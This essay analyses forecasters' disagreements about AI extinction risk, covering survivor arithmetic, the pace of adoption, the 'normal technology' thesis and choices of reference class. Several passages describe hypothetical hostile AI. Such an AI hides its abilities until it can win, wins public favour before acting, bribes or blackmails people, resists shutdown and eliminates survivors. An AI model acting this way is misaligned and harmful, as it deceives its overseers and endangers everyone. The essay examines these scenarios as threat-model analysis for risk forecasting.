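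Civilizations have collapsed even though the human species has survived. After the palace states of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks went without writing for about four centuries. The cities of the southern Maya lowlands emptied after about 800 AD, though millions of people still speak Mayan languages. In both cases, other societies survived elsewhere, and later people could learn from them. There is only one worldwide industrial economy, and it has never collapsed, so nobody knows whether it would recover.

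The 2023 study asked about lasting collapse as well as extinction, so whether civilization would recover also mattered. In a call with the skeptic Blake, a concerned participant named Wesley pointed out that the answer might still be "yes" if hunter-gatherers survived in Papua New Guinea, because world output would be below $1 trillion a year. Blake replied that the survivors would have to stay that poor for a million years.

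Individual institutions often fail. Samuel Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average and were about as likely to end at any age. At that rate, an empire has a 30% chance of ending within 78 years. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, studied hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. In both studies, the risk is hundreds of times the risk of human extinction that Laplace's rule gives. These figures count changes of rule rather than deaths, since an empire can end when a rival takes the throne. But they bear on the hope that governments and armies would hold together long enough to fight back.

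### How few survivors would be enough

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) asks how bad a disaster would have to be for its aftermath to cause human extinction within about a generation. She argues that the species can survive even if societies fail often, because separate groups in different environments rarely fail at the same time.

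She considers disasters of three sizes. In the mildest, half of humanity dies, but the climate, roads and buildings are unharmed. She doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere, though some of the specialists she mentions are more pessimistic because modern supply systems trade robustness for efficiency. If it did collapse, the remaining goods could support billions of people for only several months to a year. She expects fighting over supplies to leave 10 to 100 million people alive, who would have between a year and a decade or more to learn to farm, fish and hunt. She calls extinction "exceedingly unlikely" in this case.

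Rodriguez thinks extinction is "very unlikely" in the next disaster, a nuclear war that kills 90% of people and causes a nuclear winter. In the models she uses, temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5–10°C in the Southern, so farming might continue in Australia and New Zealand. Fallout wouldn't reach everyone either. In one extreme scenario from the 1980s, 10,000 megatons of bombs spread lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Rodriguez puts current US and Russian arsenals at around 2,500 megatons and scales the area down to 7.5%.

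In the worst case she considers, nuclear and biological weapons kill 99.99% of people and leave 800,000. She still thinks extinction is "fairly unlikely", since a group of 100 to 1,000 people has enough genetic diversity to repopulate the world. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. The tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors is just below that range and means that 99.99994% of humanity has died.

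Much of Rodriguez's confidence rests on simple arithmetic. If n groups of survivors each independently have a chance q of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is q^n. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 100,000 instead, the chance of extinction rises to 45%, but then almost every community the size of a small city would have to lose everyone, which Rodriguez finds implausible.

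She also considers evidence against her view. The hundred or so members of the Franklin expedition were well equipped and trained, but they died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for millennia, because they didn't know how to hunt there. She answers that between one and two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers and already have many of the skills they would need. Her estimates are rough (she spent between one and ten hours on most of the questions), and they exclude extinction caused by a second disaster or following centuries of stagnation.

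The weakest point for AI risk is the assumption of independence, and Rodriguez warns that her sums understate the danger if it fails. If there is a chance c that one cause reaches every group, the chance of extinction becomes

c + (1 − c)q^n.

If c, the chance of a common cause that wipes out every group, is 5%, then the chance that all the groups in her example die out rises from 1 in 3,000 to slightly more than 5%, and adding more groups can't bring it below 5%. Droughts and crop failures are mostly local, so c may be tiny for them. An opponent looking for every group would be a common cause.

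### Why the skeptics doubt anyone would finish the job

The skeptics in 2023 thought that existing weapons could not reach everyone. Ike judged that an all-out nuclear war with current stockpiles would very probably kill 60% of people but was unlikely to kill 99.99%. He noted that around three-quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live by subsistence in the countryside, so more than seven million people would survive even if everyone else died. Claire gave the example of Iqaluit, a Canadian Arctic town of nearly 10,000 people with no road access. Gus accepted that an AI might invent new ways to kill but thought that using them everywhere before people could respond would be at least as hard as inventing them.

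The tournament teams had made similar arguments. One estimated that two million people live in the Sahara and about 10,000 in uncontacted tribes. Another argued that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. Under the tournament's rules, though, it would still count as extinction if only a tribe of a few hundred survived.

Robotics matters to this argument because software alone can't physically reach people in remote places. Ash, who knew how often machines break down, doubted most extinction scenarios without "crazy advancement in robotics". Concerned participants replied that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, or do much of the damage through computer systems. The skeptics' answers suggest that robotics wasn't the main obstacle for most of them. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked what they would think if, by 2030,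 an AI-controlled robot could assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, nine of the 11 said it wouldn't change their estimate. That answer is defensible, since assembling a model car is much easier than searching a jungle. By contrast, five of the seven who considered progress in lethal technologies said it would worry them more.

Blake's best-known argument in the study is that an AI that had secured what it needed might have no reason to hunt down the last villagers. People kill the cockroaches in their kitchens, but no society has tried to kill every cockroach on earth, and most of them live nowhere near people. A tournament team made the same argument using raccoons. Gus thought a highly capable AI could have any number of goals, and put the chance that it would seek human extinction at 15%, which he suspected some skeptics would find high.

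Part of the difficulty is the deadline. Blake observed that even a virus that killed 99.9% of people would not count as extinction by 2100 if a few survivors lived another 20 years, past the end of the century. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction, assuming that human-level AI arrived by 2070, was 1% by 2100 but 3% by 2200.

### An opponent that adapts

The main objection to this line of argument is that a capable agent could find the survivors of a first attack and try again. Most past disasters, such as the plague, weakened as they ran out of victims or fuel, and survivors who found a safe place stayed safe.

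A change to the earlier example shows how much persistence matters. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance each year of destroying each of the 800 remaining groups. After ten years, each group has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having survived. The chance that none is left is 46%, and it rises above 99.9% after 20 years. In this example, being scattered only delays extinction. The calculation assumes that the agent keeps its strength and that the survivors don't get better at hiding or fighting back.

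Pascal thought an AI able to kill 60% of humanity would also be intelligent enough to wait until it could kill everyone. It might first win public favour and help build a world in which few people lived beyond its reach. Other concerned participants argued that our failure to think of a workable way to kill everyone should not reassure us much, since the AI would be better at finding one.

An AI also would not have to hunt people down to kill everyone. One tournament team imagined a system that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from rusting. This would kill even people on remote islands, even if killing them was not the system's goal. Even Ike, a skeptic, acknowledged that humans had driven many species extinct without meaning to.

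People have also deliberately eradicated smallpox worldwide. The World Health Organization's campaign traced outbreaks village by village and vaccinated the people around them, and the last natural case was in 1977. Smallpox is a better comparison than cockroaches in one respect, because people had a strong reason to eliminate it completely. But the virus had no other host, most people wanted it gone, and it couldn't plan or resist as human survivors would.

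The skeptics stressed that people would resist. Ike pointed to eight billion people with armies, intelligence services and a head start, who might have other AIs of nearly equal ability on their side. This argument differs from the one about remote villages, and the historical evidence for it is weaker because it relies on institutions that often fail under stress.

Kim argued that the AIs most likely to try to exterminate humanity would be the least likely to succeed. A weak AI has reason to fear people but may be unable to kill them all, while one powerful enough to do so has little to fear. Vincent answered that an early system might destroy humanity's centres of power out of fear, and later let the remaining people die because it had no more use for them.

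Pascal tried to shift the dispute from an AI's motives to the resources extermination would take. He asked whether the skeptics would change their estimates if it took less than 0.1% of the AI's resources. Flint said it would sway him, and Claire thought people might get rid of ants if it took that little. Pascal thought extermination for under 0.1% was unlikely if AI raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years without radically new technology, but fairly likely if output grew by 30% a year for more than 30 years. After 30 years at 15%, the economy would be about 66 times its starting size, so 0.1% of it would equal roughly 7% of starting world output. After 30 years at 30%, 0.1% would be more than two and a half times starting world output. Whether an AI would find it worthwhile to kill the last survivors therefore depends heavily on how powerful it becomes.

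The superforecasters' 18% ratio could reflect doubt that AI would try to kill everyone or doubt that it could. Suppose four in five AI catastrophes are accidents or wars in which people use AI, and 2% of these end in extinction, the same ratio as for nuclear weapons. For the overall figure to be 18%, the remaining fifth, attacks by AI itself, must end in extinction about 80% of the time. A forecaster with these estimates could agree with the concerned group that a hostile, capable AI would probably kill everyone, but think such an AI very unlikely.

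In the 2023 estimates, the median skeptic gave a 0.03% chance that people would use AI to cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.02% chance that AI would cause it intentionally. The concerned group's medians were 0.5% and 12%. The groups differed by a factor of about 17 on human misuse and 600 on deliberate action by AI. Reaching the last villages would be difficult in both cases, though an AI acting for itself might be far more capable than one used by people. If the groups disagreed mainly about this physical difficulty, the two gaps should be closer in size. Much of the difference probably comes from disagreement about whether an AI with both the ability and a reason to kill everyone would exist before 2100.

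## The expectation that the world changes slowly

Whether such an AI exists before 2100, and how much it could do, depends partly on how fast the world changes. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, published by 80,000 Hours, lists views on the speed of change among the main differences between the two sides. Skeptics tend to see change as gradual, while concerned experts expect more abrupt shifts.

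The expectation of slow change contains three separate claims. The first is that people and firms take a long time to adopt a new technology, even when it works. The second is that a machine's mental abilities take a long time to become power over the physical world. The third is that governments, companies and the public will notice a danger and respond before it is fatal.

Slow adoption and slow gains in physical power mainly affect when the danger arrives, while a timely response affects how large it is. Suppose AI is dangerous for 20 years, until people learn to control it, and carries a 1% chance of extinction in each of those years. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. If the period starts in 2060, all of that risk falls before 2100. If it starts in 2090, only ten of the years fall before 2100, so the forecast for 2100 drops to 9.6% while the total stays at 18%. If it starts in 2060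 but institutions halve the yearly risk, the forecast for 2100 and the total are both 9.5%. Two forecasters could therefore give almost the same figure for 2100 even though one thinks the total risk is nearly twice as high as the other does.

### Why the skeptics expected delay

In the 2023 study, Blake argued that old technology often stays in use longer than forecasters predict, because people are attached to it or find it more useful than the forecasters assumed. He also expected older generations to resist new technology. Ash argued that any new technology that was going to be widely available in 2030 should already have had paying customers in 2023, so virtual reality might be widely available by then but humanoid robots with human-level skills would not.

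Skeptics also expected a "long tail" of tasks that would still need people after AI had learned the common ones. They compared this to self-driving cars, which handled ordinary roads years before they could cope with unusual situations. An AI that beat people at 95% of mental work would still depend on them for the rest, which might include some of the most important jobs. Some skeptics thought developers would run short of useful training data. Two said in follow-up interviews that they would change their view of AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data the way people do.

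Some of the concerned group accepted part of this argument. Quentin thought the delay in fitting AI into the economy was the skeptics' most interesting point. Zoe agreed that building AI into the economy was much harder than demonstrating it in a laboratory, and in 2023 had not yet seen it happen on a substantial scale.

The argument about physical power starts from *Moravec's paradox*. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at board games more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. If that pattern holds, AI could outthink people long before it can run mines, factories and armies without them. James said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd to 24th centuries, because people would first have to build such an AI, it would then have to turn against them, and killing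 everyone would also take a long time. Blake thought people could probably build an AI able to invent extinction-level technology eventually, but probably not within 77 years.

The concerned participants replied that AI would shorten these delays. Teshi expected a system with human-level abilities to speed up research until AI far exceeded human experts, and Xander described a loop in which automated research improves the AI that does the research. Past technologies are a poor guide to such a loop. Tractors, for example, didn't help design better tractors, and farmers had to learn to use them. The loop doesn't require the rest of the economy to adopt anything, because AI developers use the systems themselves.

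### How much of the risk moves past 2100

Both groups thought "powerful AI" was very likely this century, with a median forecast of 90% by 2100 among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists.

The groups disagreed about what would follow. Participants gave the year by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom, out of 11, answered "never". The median skeptic therefore expected people to stay in charge for about 350 years after AI had probably surpassed them at most mental work.

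Another set of questions covered six bad outcomes. Three were kinds of extinction: through human misuse of AI, through an AI's own intention, or by accident. The fourth was a fall in population to below half its 2023 level. In the other two, people survived but were miserable, either because others used AI to harm them or because AI made life worse without anyone directing it to. People counted as miserable if the median country scored below 4 out of 10 on a survey of how people rate their lives. Bolivia, the median country in 2020–2022, scored 5.7.

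The groups' probabilities for these outcomes are easier to compare as hazard rates, because the periods differ so much in length. The conversion divides each probability by the chance that no bad outcome has happened yet and spreads the result over the years in the period. For the skeptics in 2100–2200, 12% divided by 92.4% is 13%, and

1 − (1 − 0.13)^(1/100) ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14% a year.

| Period | Skeptics | Skeptics, per year | Concerned group | Concerned group, per year |
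|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 0.10% | 35% | 0.56% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 0.14% | 3% | 0.05% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 0.03% | 1% | 0.002% |
| No bad outcome in 1,000 years | 70% | | 60% | |

The skeptics' estimate of yearly risk is slightly higher for the next century than for this one. The concerned group's estimate falls by a factor of about 12 after 2100, which suggests they expected people either to lose control of AI within decades or to have largely solved the problem by 2100.

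The skeptics' four median probabilities add up to 109.6% and the concerned group's to 99%, because medians don't have to sum to 100%. The skeptics' probabilities for the three periods add up to about a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years, while their answer to the direct question implies 30%. On either figure, the skeptics thought a bad outcome from AI was nearly as likely as the concerned group did, but they placed most of that probability after 2100.

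However, the two groups worried about different outcomes. For the period before 2100, the skeptics' medians for the six outcomes add up to 7.6%, of which misery through human misuse makes up 4 percentage points and extinction only about 0.06. The concerned group's medians add up to 23.5%, of which extinction makes up 15.5 points. If the skeptics' proportions stayed the same for a thousand years, their 40% would include about a 0.3% chance of extinction.

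The mix might change as AI becomes more capable, but even assuming human-level AI by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2200 was only 3%. Timing therefore explains much of the disagreement about whether AI will go badly wrong, but less of the disagreement about extinction.

Some skeptics expected powerful AI to exist without coming into wide use, because it cost too much or because people decided against it. The skeptics' median probability for this was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Subtracting these figures from each group's probability that powerful AI exists gives the chance that people build and widely deploy it, which is about 70% for the skeptics and 84% for the concerned group. This difference could make the skeptics' risk estimate about a sixth lower than the concerned group's, but their actual estimate of existential catastrophe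 was more than a hundred times lower.

### Slow growth and dangerous AI

The groups differed more sharply over the economy. Participants estimated the probability of "transformative growth" by 2070, meaning a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The median estimate was 2% among the skeptics and 43% in the concerned group. The highest estimate from a skeptic, 11.2%, was below the lowest from the concerned group, 15%.

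Yet the participants disagreed about whether such growth would be a bad sign. Across both groups, ten thought it would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. Vincent gave a 60% chance of catastrophe if transformative growth happened and about 14% if it didn't. He reasoned that an AI able to transform the economy would have much in common with one able to destroy it. Stella gave 1% with growth and about 20% without. Because the question excluded output from AI outside human control, she reasoned that growth on that scale would mean people had learned to control very capable systems.

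Vincent also saw that the expectation of slow growth could be correct without being reassuring. If firms take years to adopt new systems, growth could stay gradual even as developers approach dangerous capabilities. Ordinary economic figures would then give little warning.

A skeptic could also accept the concerned group's view of growth without coming close to its view of the risk. Ash gave transformative growth a 2% chance and AI catastrophe 0.1%, which would rise to 0.5% if the growth happened. Raising the chance of growth to 43% and leaving Ash's other answers alone gives a catastrophe estimate of

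0.43 × 0.5% + 0.57 × 0.092% ≈ 0.27%.

Dean, the skeptic who thought transformative growth most likely, would have lowered his estimate of catastrophe if it happened.

### AI as a normal technology

The fullest case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep control of, and they expect its effects to spread through society over decades, as those of earlier inventions did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects.

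*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the path from invention to effect into four stages. Developers improve a model, someone builds a usable product from it, people learn to work with the product, and organisations and laws change so that it can be fully used. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes only some of them. The last stage is the least predictable because it often requires many parties to act together. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

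The later stages can take decades, as they did with electricity. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine could have its own motor.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish *deployment* (making a capability available) from *diffusion* (people putting it to use). OpenAI can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight. But almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Prospect magazine also cites Narayanan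 and Kapoor's examples of hospital systems for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which were held back by the variety of unusual situations on the road.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow diffusion makes AI safer because its risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it and not when they develop it. That would give governments and firms many chances to step in. But a developer can use a new model for its own research, with access to the company's computers and code, before selling it to anyone. Such a system could cause harm before any hospital or factory adopted it. The risk of extinction may depend more on the fastest and least careful user than on the average firm, whose pace matters a great deal for wages and growth.

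Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for safety partly on slow diffusion. They also argue that people can control AI without scientific breakthroughs and without first giving it the right goals. They say that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument, since the two overlap little. A skeptic who cites the slow spread of electricity is therefore using only the economic argument.

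Critics object to comparing AI with earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a precedent. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines replaced brains too.

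Scott Alexander disagrees with the essay mainly about whether AI could improve itself. He helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the important bottlenecks lie outside the AI, in regulation, organisations and the physical world, so redesigning its software could not remove them. In September 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to such self-improvement. They conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did improve itself this way, and that if they were wrong, they would probably be wrong wholesale.

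That concession matters for anyone who wants to turn the thesis into a forecast. Suppose extinction has a 0.01% chance if AI is a normal technology and a 10% chance if it isn't. A forecaster who is 90% sure that it is normal should give

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1%.

Nearly all of that 1% comes from the possibility that the thesis is wrong. The median skeptic's initial estimate in 2023 was 0.1%, which would require about 99% confidence in the thesis if the other inputs stayed the same. The 10% risk of extinction if the thesis is wrong is only an assumption, but a forecaster who puts it much lower would need a reason other than slow diffusion.

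### What American firms did in 2026

The best ongoing measure of AI adoption is a survey that the US Census Bureau sends to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether firms had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. Adoption on this measure seemed to have stalled late that year. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp drop at the largest firms.

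The Bureau then changed the question to cover use in "any" business function, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. A Federal Reserve (2026) note puts adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025. The later survey results, listed on the consultancy Kent Applied's page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys at a time and found that the share among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October.

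The apparent stall of 2025 was therefore either brief or partly caused by the old question. If firms kept adopting AI at the 2026 pace of about eight percentage points a year, half would use it by late 2029 and 90% by 2034. If adoption followed the S-shaped curve common to new technologies, half would use it by the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033. These projections extrapolate from less than a year of data, but they suggest that basic use will become widespread within years rather than decades.

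Firms also predicted their own behaviour fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study based on an extra set of questions in the Census survey, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026 and that, by firms' own predictions, the figure would reach 22% within six months. It was 21.8% in late July.

AI use spread quickly, but in the same study, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the survey covered. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use that spring ranged from about 14% in retail to almost 40% in information businesses. It also reports no significant rise in use between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

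Health care is a partial exception to the idea that regulation slows AI adoption. In the survey that ended in early October, 27.6% of health and social-care businesses used AI, slightly more than the national average. But a clinic that uses AI only to transcribe notes counts as a user, so the figure doesn't show that doctors let AI make their decisions.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effects. It found that 69% of firms used AI, a much higher share than in the Census survey, which covers a different mix of firms and asks only about the past two weeks. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise their firms'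 output by 0.8% over the next three years. That is far below the 15% growth in a single year that counts as transformative, though the deadline for such growth in the 2023 question was 2070.

Small businesses show the same gap between use and dependence. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its training programme for small firms. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% used AI, up from 56% two years earlier, but only 15% had fully integrated it into core operations. Firms that join such a programme are probably keener on new tools than most.

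This evidence supports the skeptics' claim about slow adoption, as long as adoption means reorganising work around AI. It counts against the stronger claim that most businesses will ignore AI for decades. It barely tests the claim about physical power, because a firm can use AI to write marketing copy without letting it control machinery.

Fast technical progress is compatible with slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. They point to Daniel Kokotajlo, another *AI 2027* author, who in 2021 published a detailed forecast of the years to 2026. They judge his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but think he got the effects on society wrong, a mistake he conceded.

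Rapid progress does weaken a different argument of the skeptics, that the technology would take longer to build than experts thought. Forecasters, including superforecasters, have since underestimated AI's progress on several benchmarks. If capabilities arrive early and adoption is slow, the gap between what AI can do and what most people have seen it do will widen. The public and regulators could then have less experience of the most capable systems when they most need it.

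### Whether anyone would respond in time

The remaining claim is that people would see the danger and act. Hank expected people to shut AI down if it began to cause harm or threaten human power. Kim thought that AIs with an interest in their own survival would also want to stop anyone from building a deadly rival. Blake warned against looking only at the technology, because people would decide through politics how to use and regulate it.

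This argument had some success with the concerned group. Six of its 11 members lowered their estimates during the study, and three of them gave society's reaction as a reason. The largest change, from 60% to 30%, came from someone who had seen public awareness shift over a few months, to the point that many of the field's leading figures signed a statement about AI risk. Another participant dropped from 21% to 18% after concluding that the United States and the European Union would probably adopt useful regulation. One skeptic moved the other way, from 0.1% to 0.12%, partly because they thought AI might become so useful that people would be unwilling to restrict it.

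People need a visible warning to respond in time. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if, by 2030, AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. When the concerned participants had ten minutes to answer, this was among the most alarming possibilities on the list. When they spent at least an hour on it, the median participant expected to lower their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 28.4% to 17%, probably because disasters short of extinction would force governments to act. But the answers ranged from 6% to 90%, so the group disagreed about what a warning would lead to.

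There might also be no warning. Ume, a concerned participant, pointed out that a hostile AI would have a reason to hide its abilities until it could win. If a system had openly shown that it could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, Ume's estimate of catastrophe would have fallen from 60% to 3%, because an AI willing to reveal all that would probably be on our side.

Some past warnings have worked. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit the gases 13 years later, in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Also in 1974, biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to discuss safeguards, and the US government issued rules in 1976, two years after the call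 for a pause. Either response would be quick enough if AI became dangerous over decades, but too slow if that happened within months.

The expectation of slow change is also a reason to doubt that governments would respond in time. If organisations take decades to adapt to a useful technology, regulators may be just as slow to deal with a dangerous one. A skeptic can reply that stopping something is easier than rebuilding an industry around it, and that governments act faster in emergencies. In 2020, many of them closed schools and businesses within weeks of recognising the threat from Covid. But the virus had already spread around the world by then, and an advanced AI, unlike a virus, might try to prevent governments from acting against it.

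In September 2026, a presidential order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" led the Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its business survey. Willison reports that firms saw the new wording from 19 October. This is a small example of a government acting on AI within weeks, but the change did not make AI safer and is not evidence of whether anyone would recognise a dangerous system.

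Measures aimed at safety are better evidence, but each has limits. A developer that pauses training after an incident has noticed a problem and accepted a setback, but it can resume whenever it likes, and its competitors may not have stopped. A voluntary accord can spread good practice as long as companies give up little by following it. Laws can bind companies that would rather carry on, if someone outside the company can check what it is doing. All of these measures support the claim that institutions react, but to show that institutions react in time, the measures would have to stop a developer from building or using a system that was about to become uncontrollable.

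The skeptics gave such measures little weight in 2023. Learning whether there had been a six-month pause, or whether governments required testing before release, would not have changed the median skeptic's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. Skeptics may already have assumed that people would respond somehow, or thought the risk too small for any policy to make a noticeable difference.

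## Choosing the comparison class and the default outcome

Both groups in the 2023 study accepted the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. As Rosenberg and colleagues describe it, the skeptics thought it extraordinary that AI would kill everyone when humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it extraordinary that people would keep surviving alongside machines smarter than themselves.

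The rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence can't settle which prior to use, because calling a claim extraordinary means giving it a low prior. Suppose two forecasters accept a new finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of extinction. One who started at 0.1% should move to about 1%, and one who started at 20% should move to about 71%. The gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70, even though they agree about the evidence.

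Forecasters who take the outside view choose a prior by finding similar cases and counting how often the outcome occurred. For AI extinction, the first difficulty is deciding which cases are similar.

### Four possible comparisons

Blake, one of the skeptics, compared the fear of AI to Y2K. In the 1990s, engineers warned that computers storing the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little broke. Countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, which suggests that the warnings exaggerated the danger. To the extent that the repairs did prevent failures, Y2K is reassuring about AI only if people would heed the warnings about AI too.

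Predictions of the end of the world form a much larger class. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could be fatal, quotes a blogger who used such a class in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). The blogger put forecasts of runaway AI progress among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil" and gave that class a success rate of 0%. By Laplace's rule, the next prediction has about a 1% chance of coming true after a hundred failures, and the chance falls to 0.12%, the skeptics' final median, after more than 800.

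Someone who counted every preacher who ever named a date for the end of the world could probably find 800 cases. But most of the class would then be religious prophecy, which seems to have little to do with machine learning. If the class includes only scientists who warned that a particular technology would end the species, it has few cases. As with the survival record, only survivors can do the counting, so the 0% success rate is slightly weaker evidence than it appears. Predictions of smaller disasters don't have this problem, and some have come true. Epidemiologists, for example, warned of a severe pandemic for years before Covid.

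Participants on both sides mentioned the Industrial Revolution. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years, then within a few centuries began doubling about every 15 years. Humanity survived this 60-fold acceleration, and its population grew much larger. The Industrial Revolution therefore gives forecasters reason to expect people to survive a huge technological change, but also not to assume that change is slow.

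The concerned group usually drew its comparison from animals, arguing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents. Australia and the Americas lost more than two-thirds of their genera of large mammals around the time people spread through them, although researchers still argue about how much of this climate caused. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost only about a fifth.

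The extinction rate depends on which animals a forecaster includes. Around 350 of some 6,000 mammal species have died out in the past 126,000 years, or about 6%. For other kinds of human, such as Neanderthals and Denisovans, the rate is 100%.

Some features of these extinctions make them a poor guide to 2100. Many took centuries or millennia, and unlike people developing AI, mammoths did not create the threat or have a chance to test it first. Other features are more worrying. The hunters did not plan to exterminate any species, so a species can disappear without anyone wanting every member dead, which weakens Blake's point about cockroaches. The most vulnerable animals were also those that, like humans, breed slowly.

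### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the outside view

The argument over which class to use is much older than the forecasts. In October 2005, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it on a mailing list, starting from an article about Kahneman's textbook team. Yudkowsky said that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to permit an outside view. In his reply, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) quoted his earlier suggestion to use the class of occasions on which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it. A researcher could count how often such events happened and how long they took.

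Yudkowsky objected that Hanson could guess the answer before choosing the class. He asked why Hanson shouldn't use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He thought an outside view was worth having when an expert could report what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing, as Kahneman's colleague could for curriculum teams. Hanson answered that people nearly always think their own problem is unique, and that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He compared it to simple linear formulas, which often beat expert intuition even though the world isn't linear.

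Hanson's own outside view shows that the method does not have to predict that things will stay the same. In 2008 he listed the growth rates of successive eras. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, the farming population every 860 years, and the industrial economy roughly every 15. Each rate is more than 50 times the one before. He extrapolated that the next era's economy would double every week or two. This forecast came entirely from past patterns, yet it predicted far faster growth than anything the 2023 study asked about. The median skeptic in that study gave a 2% chance to "transformative growth" of 15% in a year, a rate that would double output in about five years.

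Yudkowsky (2008) thought this extrapolation was unsafe too. He argued in *The Weak Inside View* that a trend is a poor guide once its causes change. Moore's Law, the steady doubling of transistors per chip, held while human engineers designed the chips. If minds running a million times faster took over the design work, he would expect progress to speed up, however long the old trend had lasted. A commenter replied that chip designers already needed more help from computers with each generation just to keep the pace steady, and that people who predicted a break in the trend had usually been wrong. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know how to take the disagreement further.

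The two men continued the debate on their shared blog that November, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson argued that every comparison ignores some details, and that which details matter depends on the purpose. We need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but we need its price to work out its place in the economy. He took his own categories from research on economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out on other cases over decades. Farming, industry and AI are alike by those categories.

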